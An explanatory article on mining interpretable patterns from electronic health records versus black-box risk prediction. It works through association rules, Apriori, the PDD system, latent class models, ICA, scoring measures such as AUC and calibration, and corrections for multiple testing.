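# Interpretable pattern mining and black-box prediction in health data: when transparency justifies lower accuracy

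## What do pattern mining and black-box prediction each take from a health record?

Hospitals and clinics keep an electronic health record (EHR) for each patient, a digital file of diagnoses, test results, drugs, procedures and notes. Staff write these records for care and billing, but researchers also use them in bulk to study disease and forecast what will happen to patients. Pattern mining and black-box prediction are two ways of doing this. Pattern mining searches many records for facts that occur together more or less often than expected, and returns a list that a person can read. Black-box prediction learns from past patients to estimate the chance of an outcome such as death, using a calculation that people can test but cannot follow. Researchers disagree about when a readable method is worth using if it predicts less accurately.

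### From a record to a table of facts

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. The database holds laboratory results, drug orders, procedures, billing codes, discharge summaries and radiology reports in separate tables, linked by patient and stay numbers. *i2b2-ML* reports that it now covers 364,627 patients.

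Nobody collected these data for research, and Johnson and colleagues call such data "sporadic and noisy". The data include frequent vital signs only for the time a patient spent in intensive care. Trained coders read the signed notes and assign diagnoses for billing, and they have little incentive to rank the diagnoses by importance. Deaths can also be missing. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026), which uses the records of more than 300 million patients, notes that hospitals consistently record deaths on their own premises but may miss deaths at home.

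To mine a record, researchers first break it into attribute values, which are single facts in discrete form, such as "glucose: high" or "takes aspirin: yes". This takes judgment. In *Non-redundant association rules between diseases and medications*, Séverac, Sauleau and colleagues (2015) worked with 1,440 discharge letters from a cardiology department in Strasbourg and the matching drug lists. They used language software to extract 62,104 diagnosis codes from the three quarters of the letters that they used for mining. They then deleted codes from negated sentences, codes for acute illnesses in the patient's past, and codes that came from misread abbreviations, which left fewer than a third. The result was, in effect, a table with a row for each stay and a yes or no for each of 363 drugs and 1,063 diagnoses.

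Numbers such as a potassium level need cutting into ranges, which can lose information. Curiosity, the neural network that Nagarathnam and colleagues trained, uses 30 ranges for each laboratory test. An earlier version used ten ranges with equal numbers of results in each, which could put a mildly raised value and a critically raised one in the same range. So black boxes may also work from discrete facts, but they usually take in far more of them than pattern mining does. Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, fed their networks everything in the record, including the free text of the notes. That averaged about 138,000 data points per patient at admission.

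### Two distinctions that people often run together

In a supervised method, someone chooses an outcome in advance, such as death in hospital, and the program learns from patients whose outcome is known. An unsupervised method searches the data without using a chosen outcome.

Whether people can read the result is a separate matter. *Interpretability of machine learning-based prediction models in healthcare* (Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues, 2020) calls a model interpretable if its users can evaluate it and see reasons to accept or reject a prediction. A stricter test that is easier to apply is whether a person can read the whole path from input to output. Short decision trees pass this test, but deep neural networks, the standard example of a black-box model, do not.

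All four combinations exist:

| | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable** | A mined rule linking a drug to a diagnosis | A points card for the risk of death in intensive care |
| **Opaque** | A neural embedding of patients | A neural network predicting death in hospital |

The top-ranked rule in the Strasbourg data was "digoxin → atrial fibrillation", meaning that patients who received the heart drug digoxin tended to have that heart rhythm disorder. The mining program searched for rules without a target diagnosis. Séverac and colleagues then checked the rules against the drugs' official indications and used the results to rank them.

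The points card comes from *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023). The paper's algorithm, GroupFasterRisk, selected the card's 15 variables, cut-offs and points using records that showed whether intensive care patients survived. Being over 80 adds 13 points and mechanical ventilation adds 9. A total of 67 corresponds to a 50% risk of death. A nurse could add up the points by hand and challenge the result.

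Rajkomar and colleagues trained a network to predict death in hospital. For one woman with metastatic breast cancer, it turned 175,639 data points into a risk of 19.9%. She died ten days after admission. The team used separate networks for each type of data to highlight influential entries in her chart. This is a post hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that a second method produces afterwards, and it does not let a reader retrace the original calculation.

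The embedding is probably the least familiar of the four. It is a list of numbers that represents a patient, and a network assigns the numbers so that patients with similar records tend to get similar ones. Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Patient*, built one from the records of about 700,000 patients without using any outcome, then tested how well it predicted 78 diseases. *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (2026) reports a similar exercise in which the embeddings fell into two moderately separate clusters of patients. An embedding learned without an outcome is still hard to interpret, because its individual numbers have no medical names. Stiglic and colleagues point out that embeddings and clusters offer no comprehensible medical interpretation.

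Some recent systems don't fit the table well. Curiosity, for example, is opaque, but nobody has to choose an outcome to train it. It is an EHR foundation model, a large network that learns from many patients' event histories and can then be used for many kinds of prediction. It trains by guessing the next event in each patient's timeline, so the correct answers are already in the record. To estimate a risk, researchers have the model generate possible continuations of a patient's history and look at what happens in them.

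If a mined rule predicts death less accurately than a neural network, part of the gap may come from the rule's simplicity, and part may arise because the mining algorithm wasn't given data on who died. Comparing both with a simple points-based score trained on the same death data as the network would separate these two effects.

### What a pattern amounts to

Take an invented example. Of 10,000 patients, 500 take drug A, 400 have finding B, and 60 have both.

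| | Finding B | No finding B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes drug A** | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| **Does not take drug A** | 340 | 9,160 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Three numbers describe the rule "A → B":

- Support is the share of all patients who have both: 60 / 10,000 = 0.6%.
- Confidence is the share of patients on drug A who have finding B: 60 / 500 = 12%.
- Lift is the confidence divided by the share of all patients who have finding B: 12% / 4% = 3.

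Lift compares the number of patients who have both A and B with the number expected if the two were unrelated. In that case, 4% of the 500 patients on drug A, or 20 people, would have finding B. The actual number is 60, so the lift is 3. Some systems instead use the adjusted residual, which divides the gap between 60 and 20 by how much such counts vary by chance.

Confidence on its own can mislead. *A Study on Pubmed Search Tag Usage Pattern* quotes a rule from Taiwan's national insurance data: 77.5% of patients who took muscle relaxants and centrally acting drugs also took an antacid. A reader needs the overall rate of antacid use to tell whether this shows a link, because if 77.5% of all patients in the database took antacids, the lift would be 1 and there would be no link.

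In the invented pattern, finding B is three times as common among patients on drug A as among all patients in this table, but 88% of patients on drug A don't have it. *Discovering associations between adverse drug events using pattern structures and ontologies* notes that association rules express no causal or temporal relationship, so the pattern doesn't show that the drug causes the finding, or even that the drug came first. The arrow is misleading because "B → A" has the same support and lift, and only the confidence changes, to 15%.

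The Strasbourg rules use the same arrow for different kinds of relationship. Digoxin is linked to atrial fibrillation because doctors prescribe it for that disorder. The rule "bisoprolol → nausea and vomiting" reflects a side effect. "Metformin → hypertension" is indirect, since metformin treats diabetes and many people with diabetes also have high blood pressure. Telling these relationships apart requires medical knowledge that isn't in the table.

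### How to grade a prediction

Researchers can score predictions by comparing them with what happened to the patients. The most common score is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Suppose two patients who died had predicted risks of 90% and 40%, and two who survived had 60% and 10%. The model gives the patient who died the higher risk in three of the four possible pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

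A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when the outcome is rare. At 24 hours after admission, the network that Rajkomar and colleagues trained predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.95 at one hospital. A clinical team following its alerts would still have had to examine 7.4 patients for each death it correctly predicted, compared with 14.3 for an older early-warning score.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct classifications, is a worse measure when outcomes are rare. About 2.1% of hospital stays in MIMIC-IV ended in death, so a program that predicted survival for every stay would be right 97.9% of the time. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* says such models have no clinical value. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares classified correctly in each class. The program would classify all of the survivors and none of the deaths correctly, so its balanced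 accuracy would be 50%.

None of these scores measures calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. Out of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. A model can be well calibrated overall without ranking patients at all. For example, predicting a 2.1% risk for every patient in MIMIC-IV would be well calibrated overall but have an AUC of 0.5. When Zhu and colleagues tested SAPS II, an established score for intensive care, it ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.795, but fewer than half as many patients died as it predicted. For their own 15-variable card, actual and predicted deaths were almost equal. Comparing total deaths is a loose check, though, since a score that overestimates risk for older patients and underestimates it for younger ones could pass. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* sets out stricter levels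 of calibration, including one that requires the right event rate at each predicted risk.

All of these scores must be computed on held-out data, meaning records not used to build the model. A program that had memorized its training patients would score perfectly on them and could be useless on anyone else. Rajkomar and colleagues built their models on 194,470 hospitalizations and tested them on another 21,751 from the same two hospital systems. Zhu and colleagues tested their card on a separate database from other hospitals, where its AUC rose from 0.836 to 0.859. The AUC of SAPS II also rose, from 0.795 to 0.844, although its formula had not changed. An AUC depends on the patients as well as the model. The difference between the points card's 0.836 and the network's 0.95 therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, because the card ranked intensive care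 patients and the network ranked hospital patients in general.

### Why a comparison needs a stated task

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and causal inference, and places unsupervised methods such as clustering under description. Pattern mining also belongs there. A mined pattern summarizes what is in the records and has no outcome variable until an analyst chooses one. Prediction maps some facts about a patient to another fact. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) defines this as a search for the function f that minimizes the average loss between the outcome Y and the prediction f(X).

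The choice of measure can make a strong pattern look weak. Suppose a clinic used the invented rule as a test and flagged every patient on drug A as likely to have finding B. It would catch 60 of the 400 patients with the finding (15%) and correctly leave 9,160 of the 9,600 without it unflagged (95.4%). This yes-or-no test would have a balanced accuracy of 55% and an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, even though the pattern has a lift of 3. I would not count those scores against the pattern if the purpose was to find possible side effects of drug A.

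 A safety researcher looking for leads would still want to see it.

Deciding how to intervene requires causal inference, which neither a high lift nor a high AUC provides. Hernán and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that predicts which patients with heart failure will die within five years. A previous hospitalization may be a useful predictor, but nobody would try to reduce deaths by keeping patients with heart failure out of hospital.

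The Strasbourg rules combine drugs from the whole stay with diagnoses from the discharge letter, so a doctor making a forecast on admission would not yet have many of the facts they use. A fair comparison for drug A and finding B would give both methods only the facts known on admission, use each to estimate the probability that the finding appears during the stay, and score them with the same measure on the same held-out patients.

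## How do unsupervised methods find patterns that people can read?

Drug A and finding B were easy to check because someone had already picked the pair, but an unsupervised search starts without one. The drugs and diagnoses in the Strasbourg data can form about a million pairs and more than 480 million sets of three. A program has to search these combinations in a reasonable time and produce a list short enough for a doctor to read.

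Unsupervised methods find readable patterns in three main ways. Rule mining returns short combinations of facts. Pattern Discovery and Disentanglement (PDD), a system from the University of Waterloo, returns groups of linked facts and the patients who have them. Other methods return groups of patients, or hidden "sources" that are supposed to explain why certain facts occur together.

### Frequent sets and rules

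The classic rule-mining algorithm is Apriori, which Agrawal and Srikant introduced in 1994. *Association rule mining and network analysis of the evolving comorbidity patterns* describes how it first finds the sets of facts that occur often enough, then turns those sets into rules. In an invented example with five patients, a set counts as frequent if at least three of them have it.

| Patient | Diabetes | Hypertension | Takes metformin | Takes a statin | Gout |
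|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Apriori starts by counting how many patients each single fact applies to. Diabetes, hypertension and metformin each occur in four patients. Only two patients take a statin and only one has gout, so Apriori drops both facts. It also skips every larger set that includes either one, because a combination can't be more common than its rarest part. Since only two patients take a statin, at most two can take a statin and have diabetes.

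That leaves three pairs. Diabetes and metformin occur together in four patients, and each of the other two pairs occurs in three. All three pairs are frequent, so Apriori then counts the set of all three facts, which occurs in three patients. In total, Apriori counts only nine of the 31 sets that five facts can form, and it finds all seven frequent ones.

The next step splits each frequent set into an "if" part and a "then" part, which gives 12 rules here. The rule "diabetes and hypertension → metformin" has a confidence of 100%. "Hypertension → metformin" has a confidence of 75% but a lift of only 0.94, because 80% of the five patients take metformin. Apriori finds common combinations, and researchers need lift or a similar measure to tell which are surprising. The minimum support also removes rare combinations, however strong the link, which is a serious drawback in a search for rare side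 effects.

### Why the lists get so long

Skipping sets saves computing time but doesn't shorten the list of results. Every subset of a frequent set is also frequent, so if enough patients share the same 20 facts, Apriori returns all 1,048,575 sets that those facts can form.

One remedy is to keep only closed patterns. A pattern is closed if adding any other fact lowers the number of patients who have it. In the table above, "diabetes" is not closed, because all four patients with diabetes also take metformin, so adding metformin leaves the count at four. Only three of the seven frequent sets are closed: hypertension alone, diabetes with metformin, and all three facts together. The other four sets and their counts can be recovered from these three, because each has the same count as the smallest closed set that contains it.

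Real records rarely overlap this neatly. A single patient who controlled diabetes by diet would make "diabetes" a closed pattern again. Some programs therefore use a looser version, delta-closed patterns, and drop a pattern if a larger one that contains it is nearly as common. The list gets shorter, but readers can no longer recover every count exactly.

Even a list without redundant rules can be far too long to read. Séverac and colleagues used a refinement of Apriori that returns only non-redundant rules, and they still found 214,309 rules in 1,080 hospital stays. The team wanted rules that led from drugs to diagnoses, and 99,312 qualified. Only 910 of these linked a single drug to a single diagnosis, and 53 of those matched the drugs' official indications.

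So the team could check less than 1% of the drug-to-diagnosis rules. The rest combined three or more facts, and people would be least likely to find these by tabulating pairs. One example was "myocardial infarction, bisoprolol → hypertension", which Séverac and colleagues suggest may reflect a preference for bisoprolol in patients with high blood pressure who have had a heart attack. No reference work lists such combinations, so a physician would have to judge each one.

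The team combined six measures of rule strength, including lift, into one score, and eight of the ten highest-scoring rules were correct. The two errors were "phytomenadione → atrial fibrillation" and "furosemide → atrial fibrillation". Neither drug treats atrial fibrillation, but both associations make medical sense. Phytomenadione is vitamin K, which reverses some of the blood thinners that patients with atrial fibrillation take, and furosemide treats fluid build-up from heart failure, which often accompanies atrial fibrillation. The ranking was much less reliable further down the list, and only 27% of the rules above the score's cut-off were correct in the held-out stays.

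Other researchers shorten the list in advance. *Combined clustering and association-rule analysis for hospital costs and length of stay* allows at most two facts on the left of a rule, to keep the rules interpretable, and treats overlapping rules as families. *North–South Disparities in Multimorbidity Revealed by Association Rule and Sequential Pattern Mining* covers only rules with two or three diseases. *Deterministic Overlapping Multimorbidity Phenotypes for Leakage-Safe EHR Modeling of Incident Cognitive Impairment* keeps only rules that appeared in at least 70% of random resamples of the data and made clinical sense. Séverac and colleagues propose using the hierarchy of diagnosis codes, so that one rule about a category of disease could replace many rules about the diseases in it.

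Most of these studies also set a minimum support and confidence, and these thresholds can determine which rules readers see. *Comorbidity severity adjusted model for predicting mortality in hospitalized patients with COPD* reports two rules that link diabetes to high blood pressure in patients with chronic lung disease. The rule for unspecified diabetes has 2.6% support and 51.1% confidence, and the rule for type 2 diabetes has 5.9% support and 49.6% confidence. Both would meet the 1% minimums in *Analysis of comorbidity patterns of pregnancy and delivery complications*, but neither would meet those in *Prevalence, combination patterns, and quality of life factors of multimorbidity*, which requires 3% support and 50% confidence. The type 2 rule would be excluded despite a lift of 1.9, because its confidence is less than half a percentage point too low.

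A single mined rule is about as readable as a statistical result can be, because a doctor can put it into words and check the count of patients behind it. But mining may produce 99,312 rules, which is too many to read.

### How PDD separates overlapping patterns

In *Theory and rationale of interpretable all-in-one pattern discovery and disentanglement system*, Wong, Zhou and Lee (2023) attribute the long lists to "entanglement". A patient with diabetes and heart failure has facts about both diseases in one record, so a rule miner returns combinations that mix them. Their system, PDD, tries to separate the facts into groups before looking for patterns within each group.

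PDD begins by dividing the values of each numeric measure into ranges. The 2023 version uses ranges with equal numbers of patients. Zhou, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Error Detection Methodology for Detecting Mislabels in Healthcare Analytics*, applied PDD to 10,743 intensive care records to study sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used clinical limits where these existed, such as heart rates below 60, from 60 to 100, and above 100, and split other measures, including age and weight, into thirds.

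A clinical limit means the same thing in every hospital, but "Age: high" means only that someone is in the oldest third of the patients studied, so the same person could be "high" in one hospital and "medium" in another. Both kinds of range have sharp cutoffs, so a cutoff of 100 puts heart rates of 99 and 101 in different categories.

PDD then computes an adjusted residual for every pair of attribute values. For each value it keeps a list of the patients who have it, so it can count a pair by finding the patients who are on both lists. For drug A (500 of the 10,000 invented patients) and finding B (400 patients), the observed count was 60 and the expected count was 20. The formula that Wong and colleagues print gives:

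(60 − 20) / √20 × (1 − (500 × 400) / 10,000²) = 8.94 × 0.998 ≈ 8.9

The standard adjusted residual has a separate correction for each value, and both go under the square root:

(60 − 20) / √(20 × (1 − 500/10,000) × (1 − 400/10,000)) = 40 / √18.24 ≈ 9.4

Both results are far above 1.96, the usual cut-off for a single test, but a search through thousands of pairs will produce some high residuals by chance.

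The choice of formula matters more when facts are common, as they are when PDD cuts a measure into thirds. Suppose two facts each apply to 3,000 of 9,000 patients. By chance, 1,000 patients should have both, but 1,060 do. The standard residual is 2.8, which passes the cut-off, but the printed formula gives 1.7, which doesn't. Zhou and colleagues' 2024 formula has a separate factor for each value, like the standard one. Anyone trying to reproduce PDD's patterns would need to know which version the software uses.

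The residuals fill a square table with a row and a column for each attribute value. Each row is a profile of how strongly one attribute value goes with every other. PDD applies principal component analysis (PCA) to this table. PCA finds the direction along which the profiles differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. These directions are called components, and each attribute value has a position on every component. Attribute values with similar, strong profiles sit at the same end of a component, those with opposite profiles sit at opposite ends, and those with weak links sit near the middle.

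In the sepsis data, low blood pressure, a fast heart rate, fast breathing and reduced consciousness went together. Higher blood pressure, a normal heart rate and slower breathing formed the opposite group.

PDD next rebuilds the table of residuals from one component at a time and keeps only the components whose rebuilt table contains a number above 1.96. This cut-off no longer has its usual meaning, because each rebuilt number is a weighted mixture of many residuals rather than a comparison of one observed count with one expected count.

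Within each remaining component, PDD puts facts into a group if each has a significant link to at least one other member. Two facts can therefore be in the same group without being linked to each other, as when facts 1 and 3 are each linked only to fact 2. PDD then splits the group into subgroups based on how much the facts overlap in the patients who have them. It scores the overlap between two facts by doubling the number of patients who have both and dividing by the sum of the number who have the first and the number who have the second. By default, two facts need a score above 50% to stay together.

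For drug A and finding B, the score is 2 × 60 / (500 + 400), or 13%. On their own, they would fall into different subgroups despite a residual of 8.9. Since PDD builds its patterns inside subgroups, it might never report the pair. The rule suits syndromes in which most patients share most of the signs, but is much less suitable for drug safety. A side effect that occurs in 12% of a drug's users would score about 21% and fail the test even if nobody else had it.

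Inside each subgroup, PDD tests larger patterns by comparing the number of patients who have all the facts with the number expected if the facts were unrelated. It keeps only delta-closed patterns. The test can accept an irrelevant third fact when the other two are strongly linked. Suppose that 10% of patients have fact C, whether or not they take drug A or have finding B. Of the 60 patients with A and B, six would also have C. If all three facts were unrelated, only two patients would be expected to have all three, so the residual is (6 − 2) / √2, or 2.8, and the triple passes even though C adds nothing. PDD reduces this risk by testing only facts that already have a link to something else in their group.

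### What an expert reads in PDD's output

PDD puts its results into a large table that Wong and colleagues call a knowledge base. Each row has a three-part code for the component, group and subgroup, the facts in that subgroup, and an entry for every patient. In the sepsis study, 180 in the first patient's column means that this patient has 180 of the patterns in the subgroup. A doctor who doubts a pattern can look up the patients behind it, which is an advantage over a bare list of rules.

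The table is also very dense. Wong and colleagues applied PDD to a heart disease dataset with 270 patients and 13 attributes, and one subgroup contained 788 patterns. In the sepsis study, the eight subgroups in Zhou and colleagues' worked example contain 10,850 patterns, slightly more than the number of patients. To make the table readable, PDD summarizes each subgroup in one row that lists every fact found in any of its patterns. But no single patient needs to have all of those facts. One heart patient was placed in the 788-pattern subgroup based on 13 small patterns, so a reader who assumed the summary row described a typical patient could be badly wrong.

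*Pattern discovery and disentanglement on relational datasets* (Wong, Zhou and Butt, 2021) compared PDD with Apriori on 80 protein samples from mammals, plants, fungi and insects. PDD's output was much shorter, with 12 patterns that covered all four groups, while Apriori returned 607 rules and none for the insects. Apriori could not have found a rule for the insects because the researchers had set its minimum support at 20%, which required a rule to appear in at least 16 samples, and only five samples were from insects.

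Patterns are harder to interpret when the data is text. Zhou, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Interpretability in Healthcare Using Pattern Discovery and Disentanglement*, applied PDD to discharge summaries after turning them into word weights. Some results made sense, such as a link between a group of infectious diseases and high weights for "antibiotics", "diarrhea" and "infection", with low weights for "aspirin" and "cardiac". Another row linked a code for high blood fats to weights of 0.95% to 8.66% for "brief" and 0% to 0.73% for "found". That row is easy to read, but it's hard to see how a doctor would use it.

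The same team also tried replacing words with 50 topics, which are clusters of words that tend to appear in the same documents. The language model GPT-4 named the topics. Metabolic and cardiovascular diagnoses were associated with a topic named "The Role of Psychiatry in Managing Suicidal Ideation and Behavior". That could be a real link, or the name could describe the topic's words poorly. Zhou and colleagues found the word-based results easier to interpret.

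### Does each component have its own cause?

Wong and colleagues write that each PDD component can represent a "functionally independent" driver of the data, and they link the subgroups to "primary sources" such as the cause of a disease. They argue that a group of facts probably has its own source if it appears on only one component, has statistically significant links, and has no significant links to other groups. They describe the inference from these conditions to a source as a conjecture.

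PCA always constructs its components at right angles to each other, even from random numbers. Real causes need not follow this pattern.

Suppose that disease 1 causes cough and breathlessness, and disease 2 causes breathlessness and swollen ankles. With the effects in the order cough, breathlessness, swollen ankles, the diseases have the signatures (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If the diseases are equally common, occur independently and have effects that add up, PCA on the patients' symptoms gives the components (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1). These are the sum and difference of the two signatures, and neither matches a disease. Because both diseases cause breathlessness, their signatures aren't at right angles, so a method that requires its components to be at right angles, as PCA does, can't return both.

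Zhou and colleagues found subgroups associated with sepsis on components 1, 2, 3 and 5, and these components also had subgroups associated with other diagnoses, so the sepsis results don't show a simple match between components and causes either. Because blood pressure was mostly low in all of the sepsis subgroups, PDD seems more likely to have split one clinical picture into several pieces than to have found four separate causes of sepsis.

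There is better evidence that PDD can find groups that are present in the data. In 2021, Wong and colleagues added two artificial groups of 30 patients each to a breast cancer dataset, with values chosen to resemble a transition from benign to malignant tumours. PDD found both groups and placed them at opposite ends of the second component. This result supports using PDD to look for small groups of patients with distinctive values, but it doesn't show whether a component corresponds to a cause, because the researchers created the groups by choosing the values directly.

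### Grouping patients instead of facts

Another approach, hard clustering, puts each patient into exactly one group with the patients who are most similar overall. Researchers then look for what is typical of each group. Lasko, Stead and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence*, argue that this is a poor way to discover diseases, because patients usually have several conditions at once and a single group can show only one pattern for each patient.

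An algorithm that groups patients by the number of differences between their records tends to find the strongest pattern. Suppose diabetes changes 20 facts in a record and a rare tumour changes three. Two patients with the tumour differ on 20 facts if only one has diabetes, but two patients with diabetes differ on only three if one has the tumour. The algorithm will therefore group the patients with diabetes together and split up those with the tumour. Lasko and colleagues say that the dominant patterns in medical records tend to reflect demographics, common conditions unrelated to the disease of interest, or the criteria researchers used to select the patients.

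A latent class model is less rigid. It assumes that each patient belongs to one of a few unseen classes and that the class explains why certain facts occur together. The model estimates the probability that each patient belongs to each class. A model with two classes can show only one way of dividing the patients, so researchers may want to influence which division it finds.

In *Enhancing Phenotype Discovery in Electronic Health Records through Prior Knowledge-Guided Unsupervised Learning*, Mayer, Lactaoen and colleagues (2025) used unsupervised learning to look for "T2-high" asthma in the records of 44,642 adults with asthma. T2-high asthma involves a particular type of inflammation and tends to respond better to some drugs. Doctors have no settled definition of it, so the team had no correct labels for training a supervised model.

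The researchers built medical knowledge into the model as priors, which are starting assumptions that the data can revise. For example, some guidelines treat a blood count of at least 150 eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) per microlitre as a sign of T2-high asthma. The researchers assumed that about 80% of patients who met this threshold belonged to the T2-high class and about 70% of those below it did not. They chose similar priors for allergy codes and skin tests, and much weaker ones for everything else.

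Rates from the finished groups show roughly how such a model assigns a patient. About 36.3% of patients ended up in the T2-high group. An allergy code appeared in the records of 62.6% of them, compared with 23.4% of the others. For a patient with an allergy code, the calculation is:

(0.363 × 0.626) / (0.363 × 0.626 + 0.637 × 0.234) ≈ 60%

In the T2-high group, 85.9% had a prescription for a combination inhaler, compared with 42.1% of the others. If the patient also has one, the same calculation raises the probability to about 76%. The full model adds more facts in a similar way and also treats missing tests as information.

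Multiplying like this treats the facts as unrelated within each class. Asthma visits and asthma prescriptions overlap, since patients usually get prescriptions at visits, so the model may count some evidence twice. That could help explain why so many patients had probabilities near 3% or 98%. Mayer and colleagues take these two peaks as a sign that the classes are clearly separate.

An expert reads a table comparing two groups of patients, which is far shorter than a list of rules. After seeing the results, Mayer and colleagues suggested that one group represented "uncontrolled T2-high" asthma. This group averaged 4.1 asthma visits a year, compared with 1.8 for the others, but the average eosinophil counts were close, at 220 and 180 per microlitre. Only 8.2% of all patients had a result for immunoglobulin E, an antibody involved in allergies, and nearly all of these patients were in the T2-high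 group. The group's name is the weak point, because the same table would also fit patients who see doctors more often and therefore have more tests, codes and prescriptions. The team recommends the method for generating hypotheses and finding patients for further study, and advises against using it to predict individual risks.

### Looking for independent sources

Lasko and colleagues let each patient have many patterns at once. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which treats a record as a sum of signatures:

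X = AS

X holds the records, each column of A is one signature, and S gives the strength of each signature in each record. ICA looks for signatures whose strengths are statistically independent, so the strength of one in a patient gives no information about the strength of the others. The signatures don't have to be at right angles, so in principle ICA could recover the two invented diseases that share breathlessness, which PCA mixed together.

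Researchers can recover true sources this way only if certain assumptions hold. Lasko and colleagues assume that effects add up linearly, that the strengths don't follow a bell curve, and that the records contain enough variables to leave little confounding. They also assume that the sources are independent. Although one disease often leads to another, they argue that every disease also has some cause of its own. For example, clogged arteries contribute to heart attacks, but something else also influences who has one, and researchers use ICA to find that separate part.

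The team took 269,099 patient records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, nearly all from people with lung disease or related conditions, and turned the scattered entries into continuous curves. It converted billing codes into rates over time and filled in laboratory values between tests. It then took 630,000 snapshots of these curves at random moments, each with 9,195 variables, and extracted 2,000 signatures. Computing power limited the number of signatures, and the team suspects that the best number is much higher.

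An expert reads each signature as a list of variables, sorted by how much they change. Most of the 9,195 variables barely change, so the list is usually manageable. The signatures are only numbered at first, and the researchers named the ones they needed by looking at the variables. For example, they interpreted signature 1940 as cancer in the upper part of the lung and signature 1452 as mainly bladder cancer.

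The team checked the signatures against a published list of causes of lung nodules, small spots on a scan that are usually harmless but sometimes cancer. They found matches for 12 of the 13 malignant causes and 7 of the 23 benign ones. Many of the missing benign causes are rare, and doctors often don't record the exact cause of a nodule once they know it is harmless.

The researchers then used the signatures to predict which nodules were malignant. Six of the 20 most influential signatures were on the published list. Four had no support in the medical literature, and one of these, signature 1622, represented the length of the patient's record. The method did not distinguish it from other sources, and the researchers identified it only by examining it more closely.

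Even a correctly named signature can be hard to read for an individual patient. A record that matches one of the cancer signatures in everything except the cancer codes gets a negative score for it, which a doctor would normally take to suggest the opposite of the disease. But in patients with no history of cancer, these negative scores were among the strongest signs that a nodule was malignant, apparently because some of the patients had undiagnosed cancers.

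ICA also split single diseases into several signatures, an average of 5.5 for each malignant cause it found. Breast cancer had the most, and its signatures differed by treatment and the course of the disease. Lasko and colleagues had hoped to find different disease mechanisms, which could help doctors choose a treatment. They acknowledge that some of these signatures may instead reflect different doctors' preferences.

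## How can a real pattern be told from chance?

A program that searches enough combinations of facts will find strong-looking patterns even in data where nothing is related. Rule miners, PDD and clustering programs all have this problem. The general solution is to work out what the search would return if the data had no real patterns, and keep only results that are stronger than that.

### Testing a single pattern

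In the example of drug A and finding B, suppose that 10,000 cards, 400 of them marked "finding B", are shuffled and dealt one to each patient. On average, 20 of the 500 patients on drug A will get a marked card, and slightly under 2% of deals will give them 30 or more. The count in the invented data was 60, and fewer than one deal in a billion would produce a count that high.

That share of deals is the p-value. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the probability of an association at least as extreme as the observed one when no real association exists. Fisher's exact test calculates it from the totals in the table, without any shuffling. Researchers usually call a pattern significant if its p-value is 5% or less.

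The chance that a pattern is a fluke depends partly on how many of the tested patterns are real. In a broad search most of them aren't, so a pattern with a p-value of 2% can have more than a 2% chance of being a fluke.

### What a search does to the 5% threshold

Suppose a hospital records 200 yes/no findings that are unrelated to each other, so any pattern among them is false. They form 19,900 pairs, and about 995 of these will pass a 5% significance test by chance. They also form 1,313,400 triples, of which about 65,670 will pass.

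Even if 50 of the pairs were truly related and the test detected them all, 95% of the roughly 1,040 pairs on the list would be false. With only 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false pattern is already 51%.

Rule miners' minimum support and confidence thresholds don't filter out chance patterns, because neither compares a pattern with what chance would produce. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, cite an extreme case from a standard test dataset where the top 197,183,686 rules all had a lift below 1. This means the facts in each rule occurred together less often than expected by chance.

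PDD compares patterns with chance, but the cut-off of 1.96 that Wong and colleagues suggest is the 5% threshold for a single test. If 200 findings were unrelated, about 995 of their 19,900 pairs would have residuals beyond ±1.96 by chance, and the largest residual would typically be around 4 in size. PDD's later steps may discard many of these chance links, but the paper's main text describes no correction for the number of pairs or patterns tested, so readers can't tell how many remain.

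Wong and colleagues also say that PDD doesn't need cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, because PDD's results don't depend on the order of the records. This doesn't rule out chance patterns, since a fluke in the 270 heart patients would appear whatever order their records were in and would probably disappear in 270 new patients.

### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 19,900 pairs, the threshold becomes about 1 in 400,000, or a residual of 4.7. If the search also covers the triples, it becomes about 1 in 27 million, or a residual of 5.5. Drug A and finding B, with a residual of 9.4, would easily pass both.

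The correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of reporting even one false pattern, at or below 5%, but it also makes researchers miss more real patterns. A real link strong enough to give a residual of 3 on average would pass the 1.96 cut-off about 85% of the time, but the 4.7 cut-off only about 4% of the time.

Bonferroni is also stricter than it needs to be when patterns overlap. Llinares López and colleagues point out that many mined patterns are parts of larger ones, so their test results are correlated. Ten patterns that describe almost the same patients have far fewer than ten separate chances to produce a false alarm, but Bonferroni corrects for ten.

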